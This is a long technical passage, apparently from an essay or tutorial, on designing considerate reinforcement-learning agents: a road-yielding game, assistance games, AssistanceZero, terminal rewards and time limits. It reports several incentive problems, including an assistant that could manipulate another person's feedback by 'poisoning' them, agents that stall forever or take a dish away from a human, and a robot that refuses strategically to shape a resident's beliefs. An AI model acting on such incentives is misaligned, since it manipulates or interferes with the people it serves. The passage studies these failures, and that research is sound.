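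The equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the policies are best responses to each other from every state, including states the players would never reach. Suppose one driver always advances and the other gives way, but the second plans to stop for good if the first ever leaves the road. This is a Nash equilibrium because the first driver has no reason to leave the road, but it isn't subgame-perfect because the second driver would lose points by stopping for good.

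Shapira and Azaria prove that the road game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which one driver always advances, or returns to the road if it is on the verge. The other driver keeps going while the cars are at least three columns apart, pulls down when they are nose to nose, and returns to the road as the first car passes. The first driver scores 26 and the second 24, as in the earlier example. They go through the positions and show that any deviation causes a delay or a crash, or changes nothing. They skip a few positions in which the first driver is on the verge close to the second, but these cases are easy to fill in and never occur in equilibrium play.

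Swapping the drivers' roles gives another equilibrium with the same total score. Since the game is symmetric, nothing in the rules determines who should yield. If both drivers expect to go first, they crash. If both expect to yield, they may leave the road and return to it at the same time.

A symmetric equilibrium also exists, at least from the nose-to-nose position onwards. Each driver stays put with probability q and otherwise pulls down. If both pull down, each returns to the road with the same probability q. A driver who stays while the other pulls down gets 27 points from there, and the other gets 25. If both do the same thing, they lose a point and face the same choice again. Staying and pulling down must be equally good, so the value V of the position satisfies

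V = q(V − 1) + 27(1 − q) = 25q + (1 − q)(V − 1)

The solution is q = 1/√2, or about 0.71, and V is about 24.6. In this equilibrium the drivers fare equally and never crash, but the delays leave both worse off than a driver who simply yields and gets 26.

Few of Shapira and Azaria's participants followed either equilibrium strategy, but two of the scripted drivers did, and both scored less with real people than they would have in equilibrium. The driver that always advanced would have scored 26 if people had yielded in time, but it averaged −16.27, which means that about a third of its games ended in a crash. The careful driver fell well short of its equilibrium score of 24. Drivers might settle into an equilibrium after many meetings, but an agent that meets strangers can't count on them to follow the matching strategy.

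### Assistance games

When both players want the same thing, they no longer compete, but the agent may not know what the human wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a Markov game in which both players receive the human's reward, R(s, a, b; θ), where θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the agent starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. Researchers now usually call such games assistance games. The agent has no separate goal of its own, so on the single-track road it would pull over and never come back, like the agent with β = 0.

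Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell objects that people who know a robot is watching will probably act differently to be more informative.

In an example from the 2016 paper, a human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1. The robot assumes that the human simply makes the more valuable items. If it sees two staples, it makes 90 more, and if it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each.

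Suppose θ = 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and the robot's 90 staples 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the human makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1, but the robot's are worth 50, so the total is 51. She does better to make one of each whenever

51 > 92 · max(θ, 1 − θ), that is, when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

The robot expected this choice only at exactly θ = 0.5. Its policy was a best response to the behavior it assumed, but the human's best response to that policy was to behave differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task with 500 sets of preferences. Robots learned significantly more from demonstrations designed to teach.

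### Fixing the human's policy again

If the human follows a fixed policy π_H(b | s, θ), the assistance game becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent can't see the whole state. The state is now the pair (s, θ), with θ hidden, and its transitions are

P(s′, θ | s, θ, a) = Σ_b π_H(b | s, θ) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

This is the same averaging as before, except that the human model depends on θ. The human is again part of the environment, along with her goals. The agent learns about θ from her actions by Bayes' rule, as it did about a driver's hidden type. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits this reduction to a 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues.

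Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different reduction, in which an imaginary coordinator chooses both players' policies. At each step, the coordinator picks a rule that gives the human's action for every possible θ. With three actions and 20 possible values of θ, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids this exponential growth by using the fact that the human has full information. Its method also works for humans who aren't fully rational. But a designer can't program a person to play her half of the best pair of policies, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. They leave open how two independent players would come to coordinate.

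Putting the human in the environment also lets the agent plan to influence her. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) describes two people who want different mixes of vaccines, each with an AI assistant. One assistant could benefit its own user by poisoning the other person, so that the other assistant never learns what to make. Ward suggests having agents assume that people's values are similar, which gives them a reason to observe other people instead. Rohin Shah replied that this reason disappears once the agent has learned all it can.

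### Commitment and memory

Two kinds of model let the human adapt without requiring both players to find an equilibrium. In the first, the agent commits to a policy and the human responds to it. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) studies this case for players with the same reward but different beliefs about the world. The human chooses the best response according to her own beliefs, which may be wrong. The agent knows these beliefs and chooses its policy accordingly.

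The human faces an ordinary MDP, provided the agent's committed policy depends only on the current state. The agent's problem is harder, because the human's current action depends on what the agent has committed to do later. To make the process Markov again, the state would have to include the rest of the agent's plan. Dimitrakakis and colleagues show that finding the best commitment is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to solve every case. Their approximate method works backwards from the last step. In each state, it considers each human action, finds the agent's best mix of actions that would make the human choose it, and keeps the best result.

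They also bound the loss if the agent wrongly assumes that the human's beliefs are correct. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most

2γ · d / (1 − γ)²

where d is the largest total difference between the two players' transition probabilities for any state and pair of actions. At γ = 0.95 this equals 760d, while no policy can earn more than 20 in total, so the bound is informative only when d is below about 0.026.

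In one simulation, a human shared control of a car with an AI and overestimated the risk of accidents in the fast lanes. When the AI assumed she knew the true risk, she kept overriding it. If the penalty for overriding was small, the result was worse than when the AI adopted her mistaken beliefs. The result was considerably better than in either case when the AI planned around her beliefs without adopting them.

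If the agent committed to advancing on the road and the human believed it, her best response would be to pull over, which would settle who yields. But if she is 99 per cent sure that the car will stop anyway, driving on is the better choice by her own estimate. The scripted driver that always advanced was committed in this sense, but nobody had told the participants this.

In the second kind of model, people respond to what they have seen the agent do, without knowing its policy. The human model then depends on the history of play, and the agent's problem becomes an MDP again if the state includes whatever people remember. Suppose a resident uses Laplace's rule to estimate how often the robot gives way, and pulling over is worth 10 points to her. After six concessions in a row, her estimate is 7/8, above the threshold of 0.86, so she starts driving straight on. A selfish robot with the count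 in its state can predict this and refuse once after five concessions, which lowers her estimate to 6/8. A robot without the count would keep conceding. Neither robot could predict the behaviour of a resident who hears about its policy from a neighbour before they first meet.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that a human model with memory predicted people's actions better than one without, both when people played alone (a cross-entropy of 1.89 against 2.13, where lower is better) and when they had an assistant (1.99 against 2.12). This is only weak evidence that people adapt to the agent, because the gap was larger when they played alone, and because memory can also help a model recognise how skilled a person is.

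### AssistanceZero

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in *Minecraft* with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In it, a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Each correct change to a block earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point. Their program, AssistanceZero, predicts the blueprint and the person's next action, then searches through possible sequences of moves to choose its own action.

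In simulation, the human model made 245 block changes when it built alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built about 26 per cent of the house. With an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, the human model still made 241.

Sixteen people then each built a house alone and with three different assistants, in varying order. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer block changes with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). Participants liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. After they removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove several more.

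The study is good evidence that assistance games can produce useful assistants. It doesn't show that designers need to model people as adaptive players, since AssistanceZero is a best response to a fixed human model. It also can't show what people would do once they knew the assistant well, because each person built only one house with it.

The choice of human model mattered a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues tried models trained to maximise reward, models trained to imitate recorded people, and models that combine imitation with planning. The table compares four of these models with real people building alone.

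| Human model | Cross-entropy (lower is better) | Share of house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser, without search | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward maximiser, with search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

Assistants trained with the reward maximisers did worst when paired with other human models. This is a problem for any method that predicts behaviour by assuming people will find a best response. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) adds the difficulty that people may still be learning what they like. Someone who chooses better than another person when alone may do worse than that person when each has a robot's help, if the robot can infer less from her choices about the rewards she has seen.

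### Mistaking means for ends

An agent can also predict people's choices well and still misunderstand what they want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for healthier ice cream if she chose vegetables for her health. Similarly, an agent that thought drivers pull over because they like being at the roadside would try to keep them there.

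Marklund and colleagues show how much damage a small error of this kind can do. Their agent moves between a waiting state worth 0, a chore worth −1 and a goal worth M. At each step in the waiting state, it has probability ε of moving to the chore, which leads to the goal and then back to waiting. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a round takes 17 steps on average and earns 19 points, or 1.12 per step.

The human places a high value on reaching the chore, because the goal comes next. Suppose the agent's learned reward is a weighted average of the true reward and this value. In the example, a weight of about 13 per cent on the value is enough to make the agent stay at the chore forever, earning −1 per step, the worst possible average reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed positive weight has this effect if M is large enough and ε small enough.

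They also prove that a common method of learning rewards can produce the error in full. The method learns the value instead of the reward if people compare single steps by how good their prospects are afterwards, but the method assumes that they compare only immediate rewards. The proofs concern a very simple world, but the same error has occurred in a video game, where an agent with a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder instead of fetching the key. AssistanceZero avoids the problem because its designers specified how the reward depends on the blueprint, so only the blueprint was unknown.

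### When a fixed human model is good enough

Modelling the human as a second player makes the problem much harder to solve. The best general methods for cooperative games with private information take doubly exponential time. Assistance games are easier, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) presents the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. But even with a perfect solver, the designer would have to choose among several equilibria, and people might not play any of them.

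A fixed model is safest when both players have the same reward. If the human departs from the model because she found a better response to the agent's policy, the shared reward can only rise. In the paperclip example, it rose from 46.92 to 51 even though the robot's model of her was wrong. This argument fails if she makes mistakes, and it doesn't apply to driving, where a human driver can gain at the agent's expense.

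A fixed model can also work when the agent meets each person only once, its habits aren't widely known, and the data come from similar encounters. If the agent meets the same people repeatedly, the designer can keep refitting the model to their behaviour with the current agent, as Carroll and colleagues suggested. Once refitting no longer changes the best policy, the agent is responding well to people as they now behave. But this would be true of both robots in the town, the one that always gives way and the one that never does, so the designer would still have to choose between them.

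## What to pay when the agent finishes before the human

Even with an accurate human model, the agent's reward can be incomplete if the two players finish at different times. An MDP of the road game would naturally end when the agent arrives, because the agent then has no decisions left. But the human may still be on the road, and the agent's reward would leave out whatever she gains or loses after that point.

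In their 2022 paper, Shapira and Azaria don't say how SARL's planner counts what the human collects after the agent arrives. The rules of the game are enough to calculate what would happen if the planner ignored it.

### Waiting for nothing

Suppose the agent is one move from home, the human needs n more steps (at least two), and the two cars have already passed each other. Take SARL's weight of β = 0.13 and ignore the discount. If the agent drives home at once, it earns 30 points while the human loses 1, and the episode ends with a reward of

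0.13 × 30 − 0.87 × 1 = 3.03

If the agent instead waits and arrives on the same step as the human, both lose a point on each of the n − 1 steps before that, and then both earn 30. The weights add up to 1, so the total is

30 − (n − 1) = 31 − n

Waiting is better if n is 27 or less, so the agent will wait outside its destination for up to 26 steps. It waits because the human's 30 points are worth 0.87 × 30 = 26.1 to it, but only if she collects them before the episode ends. For other weights, the agent waits if doing so takes fewer than 31(1 − β) steps, so it is willing to wait longer when it gives more weight to the human.

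The human gains nothing when the agent waits for her. In the earlier example where she pulls over, the agent is one move from home after four moves, and she still needs three. She scores 24 either way, while the agent scores 26 if it goes home at once and 24 if it waits.

When the human is more than 27 steps from home, the agent instead leaves immediately, which stops the count of her losses. A driver who needs 40 more steps will lose 39 points before she earns her 30, but only the first of those losses counts. If the agent could cut her journey to 30 steps by staying one step to signal that the road is clear, it would lose one point and she would lose ten fewer, yet it would still leave. On a six-column road, a driver is only this far from home if she dawdles or gets stuck, so the agent would usually wait pointlessly.

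### Letting the game run on

The most direct solution is to let the process continue until both players have finished. After the agent arrives, its only action does nothing and its own reward is zero. The human keeps moving according to the human model, and the agent keeps receiving 0.87 times her reward. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues mention this option for their simultaneous reward. In the road example, there are about a hundred states in which both players are still driving, and this option adds only about ten more, one for each square where the human might be.

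Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021) discuss the same difficulty in teams of learning agents in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that sacrifices itself so that its team can win later never experiences the reward, a problem they call posthumous credit assignment. The usual remedy is to move the agent into an absorbing state, where it stays regardless of its actions until the whole team has finished.

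Cohen and colleagues advise against absorbing states because they make learning harder for neural networks. In a simple test, they trained networks to average up to ten numbers, with a fixed placeholder for any that were missing. A standard network needed more data when more of the numbers could be missing. A network with an attention mechanism, which took only the numbers present as input, learned faster. In large teams, finished agents also take up memory and communication. Neither problem matters much on the road, where value iteration uses a small table and only one agent is learning.

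### Paying once at the end

Alternatively, the designer can end the episode when the agent arrives and add a terminal payment for everything the human will still gain or lose. Let V_H(x) be the human's expected return from position x once the agent has gone, which the designer can calculate from the human model. For a last move that leaves the human at x′, the agent's reward is

β · r_A + (1 − β) · r_H + γ · (1 − β) · V_H(x′)

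The factor γ is there because her next reward comes one step later.

The terminal payment gives the same best policy as letting the game run on. If the game runs on, the agent has no choices after it arrives home, so the state in which it is home and the human is at x′ has a fixed value of (1 − β) · V_H(x′). The terminal payment adds this value, discounted by one step, to the reward for the agent's last move. The value equation for every earlier state is therefore unchanged, and so are the state's value and best action.

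The argument holds only if the payment uses the same human model, rewards and discount factor as the longer process. If γ = 1, her expected later return must also be finite, which it isn't if she may never get home. The agent must also be unable to influence her after its episode ends. For example, if a parked car could still move out of her way, a single payment would leave out the decision to move it.

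With the payment, the agent stops waiting. Driving home at once is now worth 0.13 × 30 + 0.87 × (31 − n), while waiting for the human is still worth 31 − n, so leaving is better by 0.13 × (n − 1). In the example, where n = 3, leaving is worth 28.26 and waiting 28.

The agent still needs to receive the human's rewards during the game, in addition to the terminal payment. Suppose it received only 0.13 times its own reward at each step and the terminal payment at the end. Waiting one step would lose it 0.13 points but raise the payment by 0.87, because the human would be one step closer to home. It would therefore try to arrive exactly one step before her, when the payment is 0.87 × 30. If it arrived any later, she would already have collected her 30 points and the payment would be zero.

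The payment also has to depend on where the human is when the agent arrives. If she is two steps from home, her later return is 29 points, and if she is eight steps away, it is 23. To SARL the difference is worth about 5.2 points. A model with a single final state called "agent home" can't distinguish these cases if it calculates the payment from that state. It needs a separate final state for each position of the human, and another, with no payment, for a crash. (The designer could also average the payment over her possible last moves and include it in r(s, a), since the previous state already contains her position.)

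If the human model also uses her previous position, as the version with velocity does, the final state must include it. Cohen and colleagues point out a related problem in learning. When a team may win or lose after an agent has gone, a single absorbing state gets very different returns from one game to the next. They consider using one state per outcome, but an agent may not know which outcome will follow. On the road, the agent doesn't need to know, because the human's position is enough to calculate the expected return.

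### The terminal reward in *Be Considerate*

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues developed their terminal reward for a different situation, in which the agent acts alone and other people arrive only after it has finished. Their example is a kitchen shared by university students. The agent's reward is

- α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) if s′ is not terminal,
- α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · F(s′) if s′ is terminal.

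F(s′) measures how good the final state s′ is for others. The agent has a list of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). The value functions can represent several people or the different things one person might want. F can be any of the three measures from earlier: the average of V(s′), the worst case, or the losses-only measure, which ignores improvements on the initial state.

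To see how these choices differ, suppose the next student will want coffee with probability 0.8 and soup with probability 0.2, and loses a point per step. Either takes ten steps in the kitchen as the agent found it.

| How the agent leaves the kitchen | Return if the student wants coffee | Return if the student wants soup | Average | Worst case | Losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it was | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
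| Rearranged for coffee | −4 | −20 | −7.2 | −20 | −12 |
| Slightly tidier | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −10 |

If tidying and rearranging take no effort, the agent does best by rearranging the kitchen under the average and by tidying it under the worst case. Tidying earns no credit under the losses-only measure, so the agent leaves the kitchen as it was if tidying takes any effort.

### Returning the key to the next agent

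Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the average version in Craft-World, the grid where agents need a shared key to make a box. This time the second agent entered only after the first had left. Each agent lost a point per step and couldn't leave without making a box. The first agent could also bring extra wood and an extra hammer to the factory for the second, but it lost 12 points for leaving the wood there. Their preprint describes 700 training runs for the first agent, with α₁ = 1 and α₂ rising from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01.

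With α₂ = 0, the first agent left with the key. With a small positive α₂, it returned the key on its way out. As α₂ rose further, it left the key near the entrance and carried materials to the factory for the second agent. It makes sense that there is no clear threshold for returning the key, because a second agent without a key can never make its box or leave. It would lose a point per step indefinitely, and even a very small weight on that loss outweighs a short detour.

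The two agents' combined reward was highest at an intermediate value of α₂. Under the formula, the first agent will give up x points to save the second y points whenever α₂ · y > x, but their total rises only if y > x. With α₂ = 5, for example, it would lose 12 points by leaving wood to save the second agent just three steps. As in the other Craft-World experiment, both players were programs. The first agent also knew the second one's value function exactly, so the result shows how the reward affects behaviour when the first agent's estimate of the other player is right.

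### Why an agent might never finish

If the payment is negative, the agent may have a reason to put off finishing. Suppose the next person's expected return is −25 even if the agent leaves everything in the best possible state. With α₂ = 5, the terminal payment is −125. If the agent loses one point per step and γ = 0.99, wandering forever loses it a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points, compared with 125 for leaving immediately. The large weight on the next person's return therefore gives the agent a reason never to finish, and that person can't start until it does.

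Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues list this incentive as a limitation and prove in Proposition 1 that it disappears under three conditions. If there is no discounting (γ = 1), the agent's own reward r₁ is negative everywhere before the end, and some policy reaches a terminal state with probability 1 from every state, then every optimal policy for the modified reward also finishes with probability 1.

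The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal policy might not finish. Then from some state it has a positive probability of continuing forever. The MDP has finitely many states and actions, so each step costs at least some fixed positive amount. An endless run therefore has infinite cost, and the policy's expected return from that state is −∞. The policy that always finishes takes a finite number of steps on average and then receives a finite payment, so its expected return from the same state is finite. The first policy therefore can't be optimal. The same proof works for the worst-case and losses-only payments, since they are finite too.

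The proof also needs α₁ to be greater than 0, which the proposition doesn't state. If α₁ = 0, the agent's own losses don't count, so an endless run carries no penalty and the agent does better by never finishing than by finishing with a negative reward. The Craft-World experiments used α₁ = 1 and γ = 1, so Proposition 1 applied to them. But many reinforcement learning agents use a discount factor below 1, which limits the total penalty for waiting forever, as in the example with γ = 0.99.

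When Shapira and Azaria set β = 0 on the road, making the agent completely altruistic, it never finishes. It moves down to the verge and stays there forever, which gives the human a clear road but loses the agent 1,000 points. They explain that the agent can't reach its destination because it is directly beneath the human when she reaches hers. But by the rules she then leaves the game, so the road should be free. A simpler explanation is that once she has left, every action is worth zero to the agent, so it has no more reason to drive home than to stay.

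If that is right, any β above zero would solve the problem. Once the human has gone, only the agent's own rewards are left, and multiplying them all by a small positive number doesn't change the best policy, so the agent would drive home with β = 0.01 just as it would with β = 1. A terminal payment also wouldn't make SARL stay on the road to postpone the human's losses. She is already driving, so her losses come at the same time whether or not the agent has finished, and SARL counts them either way. The incentive to delay arises in settings like the shared kitchen, where the other person has to wait for the agent to leave.

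Another option is a payment that is never negative. In a variant of their reward, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues set the payment to α₂ times the probability that the next person will be able to start their task. In their example, an agent has to put away the key to a mail room after use. Five other agents may need the key next, but not all of them can enter every room. With α₂ = 1, the agent leaves the key in the nearest room, which two of the five can enter. With α₂ = 5, it chooses a room open to four of them, and with α₂ = 25, the common area, which all five can reach. Finishing always adds to the reward in this variant, but if γ is below 1, a large payment can make the agent hurry, because each step of delay reduces the payment's discounted value.

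### Paying a share at every step

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, use a reward that doesn't depend on the timing in this way. They wanted agents to avoid unnecessary damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Their agent gets credit for the tasks it could still carry out later in the same environment, each of which consists of reaching some goal state. Let F(i) be the probability of task i and N_i(s) the number of steps it takes to reach its goal from s. The value of a state for future tasks is

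U(s) = w · Σ_i F(i) · E[γ^N_i(s)]

where w is the weight on future tasks. The agent receives the whole of U(s) in a terminal state and (1 − γ) · U(s) in every other state. Krakovna and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step. The share 1 − γ is then the probability that the agent has to stop and begin a new task from where it is.

Suppose U stays the same while the agent delays, and the agent finishes after T steps. The shares and the final payment add up to

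(1 − γ) · U · (1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) + γ^T · U = (1 − γ^T) · U + γ^T · U = U

The total is U whatever T is, even if the agent never finishes, so delaying doesn't change what the agent gets from this part of the reward. Krakovna and colleagues' U is never negative, but the calculation also works for negative values. With U = −125 and γ = 0.99, as in the earlier example, an agent that never left would lose 125 points in shares and another 100 from its own reward. An agent that left at once would lose only about 126 in total.

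When U changes along the way, the total is

U(s₀) + Σ_t γ^t · [U(s_t) − U(s_{t−1})]

where t runs from the first step to the last. The agent thus loses points as soon as it breaks the vase, not when it finishes. (Although this looks like potential-based shaping, the terms don't cancel in the same way, and the reward is meant to change the best policy.) An agent may still have a reason not to finish if its task uses up things that future tasks need. Krakovna and colleagues therefore looked for the largest w at which the agent still completed its task.

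If γ = 1, the shares vanish and only the final payment remains. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues show that this payment is then a special case of their average payment, in which the value functions describe what the agent itself could do later. They compared the two payments in four kitchen tasks to test whether it matters whose abilities the value functions describe. The table gives the extra steps for the agent and for the next user, compared with doing each task directly in the original kitchen.

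| Task | No payment | Payment based on the agent's own abilities | Payment based on the next user's abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the fridge after making a salad | 0; next user can't cook | 1; 0 | 1; 0 |
| Clean up peanuts before a user with an allergy arrives | 0; next user can't cook | 1; next user can't cook | 2; 0 |
| Put the salt back for a shorter user | 0; next user can't cook | 1; 1 | 1; 0 |
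| Preheat the oven for someone baking cookies | 0; 0 | 1; −2 | 1; −2 |

An agent that judges the kitchen by its own abilities cleans up the peanuts but doesn't disinfect, because it has no allergy. It may also put the salt on a shelf that the next user can't easily reach. The tasks were designed to bring out this difference, so they don't show how often it would matter in practice.

Both kinds of reward can also give the agent a reason to interfere with other people. In one test by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a human who would eat it. Once she had eaten it, no future task could involve the dish, so the agent took it off the belt in every episode. To prevent this, they compared each state with the one the agent would have reached by doing nothing, and gave no credit for future tasks that would have become impossible anyway. This stopped the interference,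 except when a neural network estimated the values, in which case it fell from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

The losses-only payment in *Be Considerate* wouldn't have this effect, because it compares the final state with the initial one, when the dish was still on the belt. Using the human's value function instead of the agent's doesn't solve the problem on its own either. If the meal is worth 10 points to her and she eats it before the agent finishes, her later return drops from 10 to 0, so an agent that receives only the terminal payment would again do better to take the dish away. As on the road, the agent also has to count her reward when she receives it.

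## Counting the human's remaining steps

To set the terminal payment, the designer has to work out what the human will still gain or lose. In their 2021 paper on the road game, Shapira and Azaria give the agent this reward if it arrives before the human:

β · 30 + (1 − β) · (30 − remainingSteps(s, human))

The paper doesn't say how to calculate remainingSteps. Its value depends on what the human does next, so it is a random variable, and the designer needs the human model to estimate it. If the game has a time limit, the number of steps left before that limit is a different quantity, which is known exactly and is the same for both players.

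### The expected number of steps

Let h(x) be the expected number of steps the human still needs from position x, once the agent has gone. At home h is 0. Everywhere else she takes one step and then needs however many remain from her new position:

h(x) = 1 + Σ P(x′ | x) · h(x′)

The probabilities P(x′ | x) come from the human model. There is one such linear equation for each square.

Suppose she needs k more advances, and at each step advances with probability p and otherwise stays put. Then

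h_k = 1 + p · h_{k−1} + (1 − p) · h_k

which simplifies to h_k = h_{k−1} + 1/p. Since h₀ = 0, she needs k/p steps on average. With k = 3 and p = 0.5, that makes 6 steps.

If she also pulls down onto the verge with probability d, and returns from it with probability u at each step, each column takes her (1 + d/u)/p steps on average. These detours matter because Laplace smoothing gives every legal action some probability. In squares without data, p and d are 1/3 and u is 1/2, so the model predicts 5 steps per column, although a driver with a clear road should need only one. Over three such columns, the error lowers SARL's reward by 0.87 × 12 = 10.4 points. The agent might then change its route just to avoid leaving her in squares that are rare in the data.

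Without discounting, a human who arrives after N steps has a later return of 31 − N, as in the last section, so the average is 31 − k/p, which is 25 in the example. It would be 24 if the human also lost a point on the arrival step, but under the rules only players still in the game lose points. Shapira and Azaria's formula has 30 instead of 31. This is correct if remainingSteps counts from the state after the agent's last move, because the human also loses a point during that move. If it counts from the state before that move, the payment is one point too low.

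### Why the average is not enough

With a discount factor, the designer also needs to know how the number of steps varies. Seen from the agent's last move, a reward that the human collects N steps later shrinks by γ^N. For a single advance, the expected discount g satisfies g = γ · [p + (1 − p) · g], and k advances multiply it k times:

E[γ^N] = (pγ / (1 − (1 − p)γ))^k

With k = 3, p = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the expected discount factor is (0.45/0.55)³ = 0.548. Discounting by the mean of 6 steps gives 0.9⁶ = 0.531, which is too low because arriving a step early raises the discount factor more than arriving a step late lowers it. The factor is 0.590 after 5 steps and 0.478 after 7, which averages 0.534. Her expected later return is 14.3 points, while using the mean gives 13.6.

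At the road game's γ of 0.999, the two discounts are 0.994018 and 0.994015, and both returns round to 24.86. For γ close to 1, the gap between the discounts is about ½(1 − γ)² times the variance of N, which is 6 here. A gap of 0.01 would require a standard deviation of roughly 140 steps.

A designer can avoid the problem by not counting steps at all. The value equation

V_H(x) = Σ P(x′ | x) · [r_H(x, x′) + γ · V_H(x′)]

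is no harder to solve than the equation for h, and it gives the right discounted return however widely N varies.

### A human who may never finish

*Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte, 2025) extends the usual theory to episodes of random length, but assumes that every episode eventually ends. A human may never finish, for example because she closes the browser during an online game. If there is any chance that she never finishes, her expected number of steps is infinite and the equations for h have no finite solution.

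V_H stays finite as long as γ is below 1, but a few people who never arrive can lower it a lot. If 1 per cent of people stop for good when the agent leaves, and so lose 1,000 points each, the average return in the example falls from 24.9 to 0.99 × 24.9 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 14.6. The same 1 per cent would lower the average by about one point at γ = 0.99 and by about a hundred at γ = 0.9999, so the penalty depends mostly on γ, which the designer probably chose for other reasons.

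Krakovna and colleagues read γ as the probability that the task continues for another step. Ribera Borrell and colleagues restate an old result that this reading gives the same expected return as discounting. The 0.548 above is therefore the chance that the human gets home before an interruption that has a 10 per cent chance of happening at each step. At γ = 0.999 the interruption comes after 1,000 steps on average, by which time someone who never moves has lost 1,000 points.

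Shapira and Azaria's human model can't represent someone who gives up, because smoothing makes it certain that the human eventually gets home. A designer could allow for giving up by adding a terminal state for people who have left, but would then have to decide how large a penalty leaving carries for them. For someone who has closed the browser, the penalty may be zero.

Estimating the remaining steps directly from recorded games is difficult if some recordings stop before the human finishes. Leaving those games out makes people look too fast, and treating them as failures makes people look too slow. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) addresses the same bias in recordings of robots. Its method gives an unfinished run a better estimate if the run passes through a state that also occurs in a successful run. Of the methods compared,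 it was the most accurate on successful runs but the least accurate on failures, presumably because some of the unfinished runs really had failed.

### When time really runs out

If the game itself has a time limit, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) argues that the number of steps left must be part of the state. Otherwise two situations that look identical can have different futures, and the process is no longer Markov. The value of state s with τ steps left is then v(s, τ). If the agent can't observe τ, the same state sometimes ends the game and sometimes doesn't, so the agent learns an average value that is wrong in both cases.

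The simplest example has two states. In the first, the agent can stay for no reward or jump to the second for 1 point. In the second, it loses a point at every step and can't leave. An agent with a clock waits until the last step and jumps, scoring 1. In a game of three or more steps, an agent without a clock does best by staying in the first state, scoring 0.

In another example, a car is in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue has a 50 per cent chance of moving it forward. Overtaking has an 80 per cent chance of moving it forward and a 10 per cent chance of causing a crash. If the car is one place from the exit with one step left, overtaking is the better choice. With two steps left, it is better to wait first and overtake only if the car has not moved forward. This succeeds 90 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for overtaking at once.

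Pardo and colleagues also tested proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, on 19 simulated control tasks. PPO did better on many of them when its input included the remaining time. Without that information, it often became unstable when γ was 1. In one task, a one-legged robot had 300 time steps to hop as far as it could, and it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out.

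On the single-track road, a time limit can make a selfish agent more reckless. If pulling over in the nose-to-nose state is worth 26 points, the agent should advance only if the probability p that the human yields is above 0.984, as calculated earlier. But the agent needs five steps to get home if it pulls over and three if it goes first. With four steps left, it can't get home if it pulls over, and it loses 4 points. Advancing is then better if 128p − 100 > −4, so the threshold drops to 0.75.

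The limit also puts the two players in conflict, because with four steps left only one of them can arrive. SARL's outcome weight therefore matters much more than it does without a limit. If the human cooperates, going first is worth 28β − 4(1 − β) = 32β − 4 to SARL, and letting her go first is worth 28 − 32β. At β = 0.13 these values are 0.16 and 23.84, so SARL lets her go first. SARL would go first if β were above 0.5.

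A step limit also changes the human's expected return, and comparing averages isn't enough to calculate that return. *ChronoState* (2026), a method for making language models take account of elapsed time, treats a task as having missed its deadline once the time left is less than the time required. This works when the required time is fixed. But a human who needs three advances, and has a 0.5 probability of advancing at each step, needs six steps on average. With six steps left she passes the test, yet she gets home in time in only 42 of 64 equally likely cases, or 66 per cent. Her expected later return is 15.3 points, compared with 25 without the limit.

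If people can see the clock, the human model should also depend on it, because drivers who are short of time will probably yield less often.

### What a clock costs

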